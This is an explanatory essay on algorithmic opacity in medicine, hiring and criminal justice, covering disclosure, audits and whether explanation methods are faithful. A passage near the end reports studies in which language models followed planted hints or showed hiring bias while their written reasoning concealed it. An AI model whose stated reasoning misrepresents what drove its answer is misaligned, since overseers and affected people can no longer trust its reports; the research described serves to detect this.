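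The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. One important difference is that others can question a person. A lawyer can ask a judge to consider a fact the judge overlooked, and an appeal court can overturn the sentence if the stated reasons are bad. This works even when the stated reasons are not what moved the judge, because the judge has to defend them and can expect lawyers to cite them in the next case. A flawed model can also affect more people than a flawed judge, because hundreds of hospitals can use it at once.

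Investigators can test a model in ways they can't test a person. They can submit the same résumé to it thousands of times under different names, whereas a recruiter would recognise the second copy. It therefore makes sense to test software and to ask people for reasons. The hospital or court that chose to use the software would then have to explain that choice, and a good trial of the software may be one of its reasons.

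### What a track record leaves out

A good trial still gives a patient limited information about their own case. By MASAI's figures, screening with AI support gave the right answer for about 98% of all women screened. But doctors recalled about 21 of every 1,000 women for more tests, and only about six of them had cancer, so the recall was a false alarm for about 70% of the women who got one. A woman who gets a recall letter belongs to both groups, and neither percentage shows whether she has cancer.

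This matters most to someone who thinks the output is wrong. Huang and Grote imagine a model that is right for 95% of patients and predicts that a man called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is medically sensible. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. He needs to show that he is probably among the 5% it gets wrong, and the model's accuracy can't help him do that. In another of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts. The best remedy is to let her check the records, which requires neither a trial nor an explanation of the model.

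Huang and Grote therefore distinguish justifying the use of a model from contesting one of its decisions. Institutions have to justify using a model, and experts' tests of its record work well for this. Those tests hardly help someone who wants to contest a decision about them, because that person needs enough information about the particular decision to show a serious possibility of error and trigger a review.

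In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) makes a related objection about choices that doctors and patients share. Suppose an opaque system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the system is usually right, but not why it ranks this option above less drastic ones, so they can't properly weigh the recommendation against what matters to her. Holm accepts that tested reliability may be enough for other medical decisions. The objection is strongest against a system that only names a treatment. If the system predicted her chances of survival under each option, and trials supported those predictions, she could weigh those chances without knowing how the system had calculated them.

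Outside medicine, there is often no trustworthy outcome to test against. Employers could partly fix this by interviewing some low-scoring applicants at random and seeing how they do, though few would want to hire people their own software scored poorly. No experiment could show what grades students would have earned in England's cancelled exams. A test can also mislead if it measures the wrong outcome. The care-management score that Obermeyer's team studied would have passed any test that used cost as the measure.

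People can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a system is fair, as ProPublica and Northpointe did about COMPAS. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that when hospitals use AI to allocate scarce resources, fair procedure requires explanations as well as accuracy. This seems right for a patient who loses a place in intensive care. That patient has a claim to know that the hospital used acceptable criteria, even if those criteria save the most lives.

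Patients and applicants can't run trials, because they have only their own case. Huang and Grote suggest letting them test the model with a limited number of questions, with help from a trained case worker. They discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers turned down after a personality test. He could have asked whether a better test result would have won him an interview, and then whether a different race would have. Some applicants would also have to ask about combinations of characteristics. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a White man with the same record. With three suspect characteristics there are seven combinations to try, and with ten there are 1,023. Huang and Grote would limit the number of questions because too many would let people copy the model or extract private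 data from it. Companies have little reason to allow any questions if they expect the answers to be used against them.

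## The case for forced disclosure, and the case for refusing to predict

A court or legislature could force companies to answer questions about their software. People who favour this argue that most of the harmful opacity in these systems is the companies' choice. Northpointe could have published the COMPAS formula, and Epic could have published the weights of its first sepsis model. Even if nobody can follow how a model works, the company can disclose what outcome it trained the model to predict, what data it used and how often the model is wrong. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) adds that the company chose to use a model nobody can follow.

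Other critics would object to some systems even if their owners disclosed everything, because they think some decisions about people should not rest on predictions.

### Trade secrets in criminal cases

Glenn Rodríguez had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation when New York's parole board turned him down in 2016, as the law professor Rebecca Wexler recounted in *The New York Times* the following year. His COMPAS score was high, and he found a mistake in one of the answers used to calculate it. Because the company that makes COMPAS kept the weights secret, he couldn't show how much the mistake mattered, and nobody corrected it. The board granted him parole in 2017, even though he still had the same faulty score.

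In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), Wexler argues that companies should have no special privilege to withhold trade secrets in criminal cases. Trade secret law exists mainly to stop competitors from taking a company's work, and a murder defendant is not a competitor. A judge can order the company to show its code to the defence's experts and forbid them to share it, as judges often do in lawsuits between rival firms. The New Jersey court that gave Pickett's experts access to TrueAllele's code used such an order. But this remedy does little for people outside a courtroom.

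### Proving that an agency followed its rules

Some public bodies have a better reason for secrecy. A tax agency that published its rules for choosing whom to audit would help people cheat. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and six colleagues proposed a way for such an agency to prove, without publishing its rules, that it fixed them in advance and applied the same ones to everyone. They called this *procedural regularity*.

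The agency first combines its rule *f* with a random string *r* and runs both through a hash function *H*, which turns any text into a short code *c*. It publishes *c*. Nobody can work back from the code to the rule, and the agency can't later find a different rule that gives the same code. When it decides a case with record *x* and result *y*, it also issues a *zero-knowledge proof*. This is a mathematical proof that the agency knows an *f* and an *r* for which

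$$H(f, r) = c \quad \text{and} \quad f(x) = y$$

and it reveals neither of them. Anyone can check the proof with ordinary software. If a dispute reaches court, a judge can order the agency to hand over *f* and *r* and confirm that they produce the published code.

This guards against officials who change the rules for particular people, but it can't show that the rules are good. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, borrows a distinction from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. A decision can be arbitrary because someone applied the rules inconsistently, or because the rules had no good reason behind them. The chapter's example is a coach who always picks runners by the colour of their sneakers, and who could therefore still prove procedural regularity.

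### Deciders as agents of the public

Cofone and Strandburg want disclosure to reveal bad rules as well as broken ones. They borrow from economics the idea of a *principal*, such as a homeowner, who relies on an *agent*, such as a builder, who has their own interests and whose work is hard to inspect. They treat the public as the principal and the people who build or use decision systems as its agents. This is a familiar way to think about a parole board, but they extend it to private employers because anti-discrimination law makes employers partly responsible for carrying out a public aim. The extension is open to dispute because companies are often legally free to make badly reasoned decisions, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that the scope of these agents' duties is contested and don't try to settle it.

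An agent can fail the public when it designs the system. An employer with far more good applicants than vacancies loses little by rejecting some of them, but it pays for every interview with a poor one. It therefore has reason to focus on screening out poor applicants and neglect mistaken rejections, even though these do great harm to the people rejected. Afterwards it has a reason to hide what it did. It is unlikely to admit this, and may instead say that disclosure would let applicants game the system or competitors copy it. Such claims are sometimes true, so outsiders need a way to check them.

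Cofone and Strandburg propose publishing an *error profile* for every system used for important decisions, which would count each kind of mistake for each group of people. Suppose software screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and a careful review later finds that 500 in each group were qualified. The profile would show how many qualified applicants the software rejected and how many unqualified applicants it accepted in each group.

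| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified but rejected | 60 of 500 (12%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Unqualified but interviewed | 70 of 500 (14%) | 30 of 500 (6%) |
| All mistakes | 130 of 1,000 (13%) | 130 of 1,000 (13%) |

The vendor could truthfully advertise that the software is 87% accurate for both groups, but its mistakes tend to help people in group A and harm people in group B. Under Cofone and Strandburg's proposal, this pattern would create a *rebuttable presumption* in favour of further disclosure, meaning that the employer must disclose more unless it can justify the pattern. It might show that it had little data on group B and that collecting more would cost too much. If its answer is unconvincing, a regulator could demand more information in stages, starting with the training data's sources and then the list of features.

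Making one kind of error more often than another can also need justifying, even when there is no difference between groups. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free because the alternative is punishing more innocent people. Cofone and Strandburg think a food aid programme should similarly accept some undeserved payments, because turning away a hungry family is worse. If a programme instead wrongly refused aid more often than it wrongly paid it, the people running it would have to explain why.

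One weakness of the test is that Cofone and Strandburg set no threshold for how large a gap must be. They call the dividing lines a matter of judgement that varies by context. The test is also less reliable for small groups. With 50 qualified applicants per group instead of 500, a gap between 12% and 20% could easily be chance.

A more basic problem is that when groups have different shares of qualified people, even a carefully designed score will usually have uneven error rates across them, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. The presumption would therefore fall on honest and self-serving designers alike. It is still a reasonable way to decide whom to question, but the error profile is weaker evidence of bad motives than Cofone and Strandburg suggest.

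Employers also rarely know which rejected applicants were qualified. Cofone and Strandburg reply that a company that can't estimate its error rates shouldn't use the system for important decisions, and that a legal duty would push companies to estimate them. In the meantime, a regulator could check how many people from each group the software selects, which doesn't require knowing who was qualified.

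### When secrecy is justified

De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, explains why gaming is a worry for predictions in particular. If hotels learn that guests rate them on cleanliness, they clean the rooms, and everyone is better off. But a credit card history only helps to predict whether someone will repay a loan, so a borrower who learns what lenders look for might improve the history without becoming more likely to repay.

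According to Cofone and Strandburg, disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only under four conditions. The score must be a loose stand-in for what matters, people must be able to change the disclosed facts, doing so must take little effort or money, and the change must raise the score without making the person more deserving.

They imagine a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it looks for five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, it can safely publish the rule, because hardly anyone would do all that just to get the job. If it looks for a single ten-hour stint, people will game the rule, but one stint was poor evidence of devotion anyway. Occasionally a good indicator is also easy to game. Being seen at a gang's secret hideout is strong evidence of membership until the gang learns that the police are watching and moves.

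By these conditions, a court could safely publish the points a risk score gives for age or past convictions, since defendants can't change either. It would have more reason to withhold how the score treats answers about a defendant's attitudes. Cofone and Strandburg concede that secrecy may be the best option for some middling systems, because a version that nobody could game would be too expensive or inaccurate.

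They are more sceptical about trade secrets. The main argument for protecting these is that companies will invest less in new products if competitors can copy them at once. In most industries the protection is temporary, because competitors can buy the product and take it apart. Nobody can do this with a hiring model, because its results are scattered among thousands of applicants who each see only their own. A vendor may also have exclusive access to the data, which it perhaps collected cheaply as a by-product of other work. Secrecy can therefore last much longer than the investment justifies. The argument is also weaker when a government commissions a system, because the price already covers the development.

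This reasoning seems sound for COMPAS-like scores, but Cofone and Strandburg don't measure how much disclosure would reduce innovation. They accept that an accurate commercial system has the best claim to secrecy. But buyers often can't judge the quality of such a system even after using it, so without some disclosure the market may reward vendors for good advertising instead of good predictions.

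Giving different people access to different information resolves much of the conflict. De Laat concludes that only oversight bodies should see everything, partly because publishing the training data could expose private details about the people in it. Cofone and Strandburg prefer public disclosure, including of error profiles, but would let auditors, expert agencies or courts examine details that applicants could game or competitors could copy. These intermediaries have interests of their own, however, and an auditor who depends on the company for fees has a reason to be lenient.

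### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has tried forced disclosure. Its Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers that use such software must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the software. The auditor compares selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law doesn't stop employers from using software that does badly in the audit.

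For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posing as job seekers checked the websites of 391 employers in the winter after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same product and only one would need an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. The researchers call this "null compliance", since an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer owed one.

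Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above the regulators' warning level of 0.8. The software might treat groups fairly evenly, or employers with bad results could have withheld them. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, but publishing a bad ratio could lead to a discrimination lawsuit that costs more.

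The ratio can also miss the problem in the table above. The software there would interview 510 people from group A and 430 from group B, a ratio of 0.84, and an audit would not show that the software rejected many more qualified people from group B.

More audits appeared later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public report they could find by early November 2024, 44 in total, covering 116 audits. That is still few for a city of New York's size, though nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

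The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover the law's first two years. The department had found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. The staff also rang the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

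The department has since become more active. In November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale told its clients in *Don't Try This in New York City* to expect tougher enforcement under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff and a new research division. Algorithmic decisions are among the department's priorities, and the firm advised companies to list the hiring tools they use.

New York's experience is weak evidence against forced disclosure in general, because the city let employers decide whether the law applied to them, placed no duties on vendors and kept no central register of audits. A bad audit result leads to no further disclosure. Employers behaved much as Cofone and Strandburg would predict for anyone who can choose what to reveal. A stronger law would at least have to remove that choice.

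### Decisions that should not rest on predictions

Disclosure may even help a system that ought not to exist. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that people should ask whether an institution may use an automated method at all before asking whether it treats groups equally. Many companies find it fairly easy to give different groups favourable decisions at equal rates, and can then present the system as fair. In their example, making facial analysis equally accurate for all races would not answer the objection to using it for oppressive purposes.

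In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan make the case against a particular kind of system. *Predictive optimization* means using machine learning to predict a person's future and then deciding about that person on the basis of the prediction. COMPAS and Wisconsin's dropout scores fit this definition. Software that looks for cancer on a scan doesn't, because the cancer is already there. After going through 387 reports, articles and web pages, the researchers chose eight important systems, COMPAS among them, and found that seven objections applied to all eight:

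- An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision, because it doesn't show what would help.
- Developers often can't measure what they care about, so they predict something else, such as arrests in place of crimes.
- The people a system scores may differ from the people in its training data.
- Many events in people's lives are hard to predict, however much data there is.
- Adjusting the model can't fully repair unequal performance between groups.
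- Giving people a real chance to contest decisions uses up much of the money that automation was meant to save.
- People change their behaviour once they know what the system rewards.

Developers usually promote these systems as accurate, fair and efficient, but the researchers conclude that they fail on those terms. Short of a ban, the researchers would put the burden on developers to prove that a system isn't harmful. Some developers could meet part of that burden. A randomised trial can test whether a prediction leads to better decisions, and a local trial can test it on the people the system would be used on. Testing does less to answer the objection about contesting decisions, because a system can be accurate on average and still be too expensive to run if every rejected person gets a proper hearing.

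In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need to know the rules an institution applies to them so that they can look after their own interests. Before a decision, knowing the rules lets them plan, for example by taking a course that an employer values. Afterwards, it lets them spot a mistake and hold the institution to account. Vredenburgh calls this *informed self-advocacy*. Rodríguez had lost the second part of this, since he could see the mistake but couldn't use it to argue his case.

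This is a good argument against secret or unreadable scores, but it doesn't rule out prediction itself. A published points score tells people which facts count and by how much. Some people could still do little with that information, because a defendant can't change their age or undo an arrest. Simon Chesterman, in *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, instead distinguishes between types of decision. Good results can be enough to justify a medical treatment, but a court has to assess the individual case, and its ruling is legitimate partly because the process is open. Chesterman suggests that perhaps machines should not make some decisions when nobody can explain the system.

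### Compared with what

One objection to refusing to predict is that someone still has to decide, and an unaided person may do worse. Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using records of people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model to predict which defendants would miss their court dates if released. In a simulation, following the model's ranking could have cut missed dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more missed dates.

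Those are large gains, and anyone who wants judges to ignore predictions should have an answer to them. In the simulation, however, judges followed the ranking, which real judges often don't do, and the court's only choice was whom to jail. Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah reported in 2020 that text-message reminders cut missed court dates by about 21% among New Yorkers summoned for minor offences. The reminders required no predictions. The two results aren't directly comparable, because these were different defendants facing less serious charges, but the reminders show why Wang and colleagues separate predicting an outcome from changing it.

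Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan also reject comparing software with a lone human mind, even if people explain their own thinking poorly. Because individuals are inconsistent and hard to read, companies and public bodies seldom leave hiring or admissions to one person's instinct. They use written criteria, several staff and some way to appeal. Software can remove these protections. The chapter describes an assessor filling in a form to decide how much home care a disabled person needed. The assessor entered "none" for foot problems because the person was an amputee. A human reviewer who met the applicant would have seen the answer was absurd, but the program had no place to record the reason for it.

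The comparison therefore depends on what the institution would do without the model. A hospital that turned off a well-tested sepsis alert might miss more cases. Wisconsin could have directed help to struggling schools without scoring any child. Cofone and Strandburg point out that society already uses lotteries and age limits where a finer judgement would not be worth the effort. An employer with 500 qualified applicants and time for 20 interviews could draw names at random. It would lose any real information in the software's ranking, but for most hiring software nobody outside the company has been able to measure how much there is.

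## Do the explanations describe what the model did?

An employer that keeps its screening software can give rejected applicants reasons, either by running a post-hoc method or by asking a language model to explain its answer. Applicants can rely on those reasons only if they are accurate. Researchers call an explanation *plausible* if it seems reasonable to the reader, and *faithful* if it describes what the model did. If a metal marker on an X-ray triggers an alert and a radiologist attributes the alert to cloudy lungs, the explanation is plausible but not faithful.

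Researchers test an explanation by working out what should happen if it is right, then checking whether it does. They can't compare it with the true explanation, because people ask for explanations when they don't know the true one.

### Tests without an answer key

One kind of test removes the parts of the input that an explanation lists as important. Suppose a model reads the facts of a human-rights case and gives a 90% chance that the state violated the right to a fair trial, and an explanation highlights 20 words. If the figure falls to 30% without those words, the prediction seems to have depended on them. If it stays near 90% when the model is given only those words, they were enough to produce the prediction. Researchers call the first property *comprehensiveness* and the second *sufficiency*.

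In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) ran both tests on a model that predicts alleged violations from judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They added a training penalty intended to weaken stereotypes. The penalty didn't reduce the gaps between demographic groups or change the model's accuracy, but the highlighted words became less sufficient in all five training runs. An auditor would therefore have been wrong to take the changed explanations as a sign of changed fairness. A penalty built from randomly shuffled word pairs had the same effects.

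Deletion is an imperfect test because a text with 20 words missing looks unlike anything in the training data. The model's output may change because the text is odd, rather than because the model relied on the missing words.

Researchers can also train a model to rely on a known cue and check whether an explanation reveals it. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, did this with a model trained to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. But a method that finds a deliberate fault may still miss faults that arise by accident.

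### Heat maps that ignored the network

Heat maps colour the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that describes the network should change. Maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a network.

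A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels, which is like assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. The same two methods failed, while plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed both tests. Some of the maps from the failed methods still looked convincing because they highlighted the object in the picture, which people expect a network to use.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the results depend on the task. When it used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed the tests. It also pointed out that nobody knows what the correct map is. These tests are therefore better at raising doubts about a method on a particular kind of image than at showing that it works or fails on all images.

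### Methods that disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used feature attributions at work. 21 of them had often seen two methods explain the same prediction differently.

The team then compared six methods using rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They trained a neural network to reproduce COMPAS's high and low ratings from seven features. Of the 15 pairs of methods, 10 had a negative correlation for several defendants. Agreement was better in some settings, such as photographs divided into patches, where LIME and a version of SHAP had an average correlation of 0.90.

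When the team showed conflicting explanations to people who worked with these methods, 86% of the answers were either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or an admission of not knowing what to do.

Defenders reply that the methods often measure different things. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that this, rather than a difference in quality, causes most of the disagreement. Suppose a risk score is

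$$2 \times \text{prior arrests} + 0.1 \times \text{age}$$

and a defendant is 40 with one prior arrest. A *gradient* measures how much the score rises when a fact goes up by one, which gives 2 for arrests and 0.1 for age. Multiplying each gradient by the defendant's own value gives 2 for arrests and 4 for age. Arrests come first on one measure and age on the other, and both calculations are correct.

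Krishna and colleagues' results on the COMPAS data fit this reply well. Plain gradients agreed strongly with a smoothed version of themselves, and gradients multiplied by the input agreed strongly with a related method, Integrated Gradients. The strong disagreements were between those two groups. *GRANITE* (2026) traces other disagreements to how a method fills in missing facts and how it divides the effect of facts that act together.

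This is a good defence of the mathematics, but it does little for a defendant who sees only one of the lists.

### When an attribution is no better than a guess

Many people who read an attribution want to know whether the score would change if a fact changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of methods can't reliably show this. The family includes every method that is both *complete* and *linear*, such as SHAP. A method is complete if the credits add up to the difference between a person's score and the average score. It is linear if each feature's credit depends only on that feature's own effect when the model adds up separate effects.

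Suppose a risk model takes a single blood test as its only input, and a patient's score is 0.5, which is also the average. The test's attribution has to equal the difference between the patient's score and the average, so it is zero. One model might give everybody 0.5, while another might give scores that rise steadily with the test result, with this patient in the middle. A different test result would change the patient's score in the second model but not in the first, yet the attribution is zero in both.

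The theorem concerns any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two such possibilities:

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Here sensitivity is the chance of detecting that a model responds to the feature when it does, and specificity is the chance of concluding that a model doesn't respond when it doesn't. Each is calculated for the model for which that chance is lowest. Deciding by coin toss gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to exactly 1.

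The proof assumes that the feature can take a continuous range of values, that the comparison group includes values some way from the patient's own, and that the model could have many different shapes, as a neural network can. It doesn't apply to a simple weighted sum, for which most attribution methods give the right answer. The proof covers the worst case, so real networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training networks on ordinary datasets, and SHAP performed about as well as guessing there too. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

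People have drawn this kind of conclusion from attributions. The paper cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival results. Such a rule might have no effect, but a Shapley value near zero isn't enough to establish that.

### Same prediction, different reasons

Equally accurate models can give one person different results, or the same result for different reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) measured how often the reasons differ when the results agree. The study fitted a logistic regression and four kinds of tree-based model to each of 24 datasets. For the test cases on which all five models agreed, about 68% on average, it compared the SHAP feature rankings for each pair of models.

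In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the regression. On the COMPAS data, a boosted-tree model and the regression rated the same defendants high-risk, but the main reason was prior convictions in the tree model (38% of the credit) and age in the regression (42%).

On US census data, sex was among the regression's main reasons for predicting a person's income. The boosted trees relied instead on marital status and relationship, which can stand in for sex, so an auditor who looked only for the word "sex" would have flagged only the regression.

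A further comparison added neural networks:

| Types of model compared | Average rank correlation | Share of pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 46.9% |
| Neural and tree | 0.51 | 48.8% |

The study concludes that the type of model determines the explanation. The table supports this for trees and linear models, but two neural networks disagreed almost as often as models of different types.

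The size of the effect is uncertain for other reasons too. The models were only roughly equal in accuracy, averaging 79% for the regression and 82% to 83% for the trees. The study also used one version of SHAP for the trees and another for the regression, which could account for part of the gap. When it used LIME for both, on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08.

In one experiment, boosted-tree models trained with different random seeds gave identical rankings, but the models themselves were probably identical because the software's default settings involve no random sampling. The result therefore doesn't settle the cause.

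Each explanation may still have described its own model correctly. But when a defendant hears that age was the main reason, that reason reflects the developer's choice of software as well as the case.

### Two facts that are nearly the same

Records often contain facts that overlap. Suppose a model uses a defendant's number of prior arrests, *A*, and number of prior charges, *C*, which are almost always equal. Fitting could produce either of these formulas:

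$$f = 3A + C \qquad\qquad g = A + 3C$$

When *A* equals *C*, *f* and *g* both give 4*A*, so they predict equally well. But an attribution ranks arrests as the most important factor for *f* and charges as the most important for *g*.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that no ranking of features can avoid this conflict. They considered three properties. A *faithful* ranking follows the order of the model's own attributions. A *stable* ranking is the same for every model that training might produce. A *complete* ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

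Suppose a ranking were faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it must put either arrests or charges first. If it puts arrests first, then because it is stable it must also do so for *g*, and so it isn't faithful to *g*. If it puts charges first, it isn't faithful to *f*. A computer has checked the proof.

The proof treats the attributions as correct, so "faithful" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of this section. It assumes only that training can produce two models that rank some pair of features in opposite orders. The researchers argue that this is bound to happen when features are interchangeable and training involves chance. Correlation alone doesn't guarantee it. If income and debt were correlated but income predicted unpaid loans much better, every good model might rank income first.

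The problem does seem to be common, since the researchers found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also estimated how lopsided the credit can become. For boosted trees and two features with correlation *ρ*, the favoured feature should get

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times as much credit as the other, or about 5.3 times when *ρ* is 0.9. In their own experiments at that correlation, the models used the favoured feature only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often, so the formula greatly overstates the imbalance for trees of ordinary size.

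Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. A developer would train 25 or more models, average their attributions and report a tie between features whose order is unclear. In the example, averaging *f* and *g* gives arrests and charges equal weight. This is sensible if a lender or court wants to know which facts predict the outcome.

It is the wrong answer for a defendant whom the court scored with *f*, because the defendant needs the attribution for that model, even if retraining would change it. If a clerk recorded one arrest too many, the defendant's score is 3 points too high, whereas one extra charge would add only 1 point.

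### Reasons that language models write

A *chain of thought* is the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls it faithful only if it identifies every factor that mattered to the answer and correctly describes how those factors worked together.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested models by planting hints, such as a suggested answer, in the questions. If removing the hint changes a model's answer, the hint influenced that answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues ran similar tests in 2025. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises both studies as finding that models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

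In 2025, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found the same problem in hiring. When they added realistic details to the task, such as a description of the company's culture, models favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this, so a recruiter could not have detected the bias by reading it.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right, as it might in a long calculation. This is less reassuring for hiring, because a model can probably accept or reject a résumé without writing anything down first. The paper also cites evidence that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

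Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting or altering that reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that this test overstates the dependence, because disrupting the format alone changes answers. When it compared partial reasoning with neutral filler, it still found a modest dependence.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) tested eight models on 200 factual questions in which the prompt could conflict with what the model had learned in training. Only OpenAI's GPT-4o showed a statistically reliable link between its stated reasoning and its decisions. In models that reason privately before replying, that private reasoning was more closely related to the decision than the reasoning shown to users.

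Planted hints can also make a remedy look better than it is. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a training method that gained 35 percentage points in tests with hints but only 2 points on more general questions. The researchers therefore studied odd behaviour that arose without planted hints. For example, a model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts because the parameter names "max" and "min" misled it. When the researchers renamed these parameters "a" and "b", the model misdescribed the code in only 1 of 30 attempts.

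Thousands of such experiments tested tools that read a model's internal numbers, including sparse autoencoders and the newer method that translates the numbers into text. Another AI system had to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. It did no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone. The translated text usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but when the detail did cause the behaviour, the text stated this in only 0.6% of cases.

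The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find secrets that researchers had deliberately trained into models. These tools may therefore be more useful for suggesting what to investigate than for establishing why a model gave a particular answer.

### Checking the reasons for one system

In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) review evidence that whoever supplies an explanation can manipulate it to make a discriminatory model look fair. A hospital or court therefore needs a check that doesn't depend on what the supplier says.

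The most direct way to check an explanation is to change the input and run the system again. Bilodeau and colleagues found that for a precise question, running the model many times can work better than elaborate attribution methods. If a hospital tells a patient that two emergency visits put them on a high-risk list, an auditor can remove the visits from the record, rerun the system and see whether the patient is still on the list. If the visits also led to new prescriptions, the auditor should run it again with both the visits and the prescriptions removed, and report both results.

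An auditor also has to know how much explanations vary between runs when nothing has changed. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) replaced exact ages with the midpoints of age bands and compared explanations of a model's income predictions for the same 120 people. SHAP's attribution to age changed by more than its ordinary variation between runs in all six versions of the experiment, but LIME's did so in only two. Without measuring that variation, Patel could have mistaken noise for an effect in the other four LIME results. The ranking of features hardly changed with either method.

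Language models need many runs because their answers vary. If an auditor runs each of two versions of a résumé *n* times and gets a "yes" in shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of the runs, the margin of error on the difference is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With 30 runs of each version and shares near 50%, the margin of error is 25 percentage points, which is small enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the code example. To reduce the margin to two points, roughly the racial gap that Gao's team found in GPT-3.5-turbo, the auditor would need about 4,800 runs of each version.

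Testing an explanation directly requires access to the exact version of the system that made the decision. An employer that rents a language model may lose that access when the vendor retires the version it used. A defendant usually can't run COMPAS, and so has no direct way to test any explanation of its score.

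## Do explanations improve human decisions?

Hospitals, employers and courts often respond to worries about black-box systems by promising that a person makes the final decision. That person is supposed to notice the system's errors, and an explanation is supposed to make them easier to notice. Researchers have tested both ideas by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines *over-reliance* as accepting a system's wrong output or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate.

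### Heat maps and a biased model

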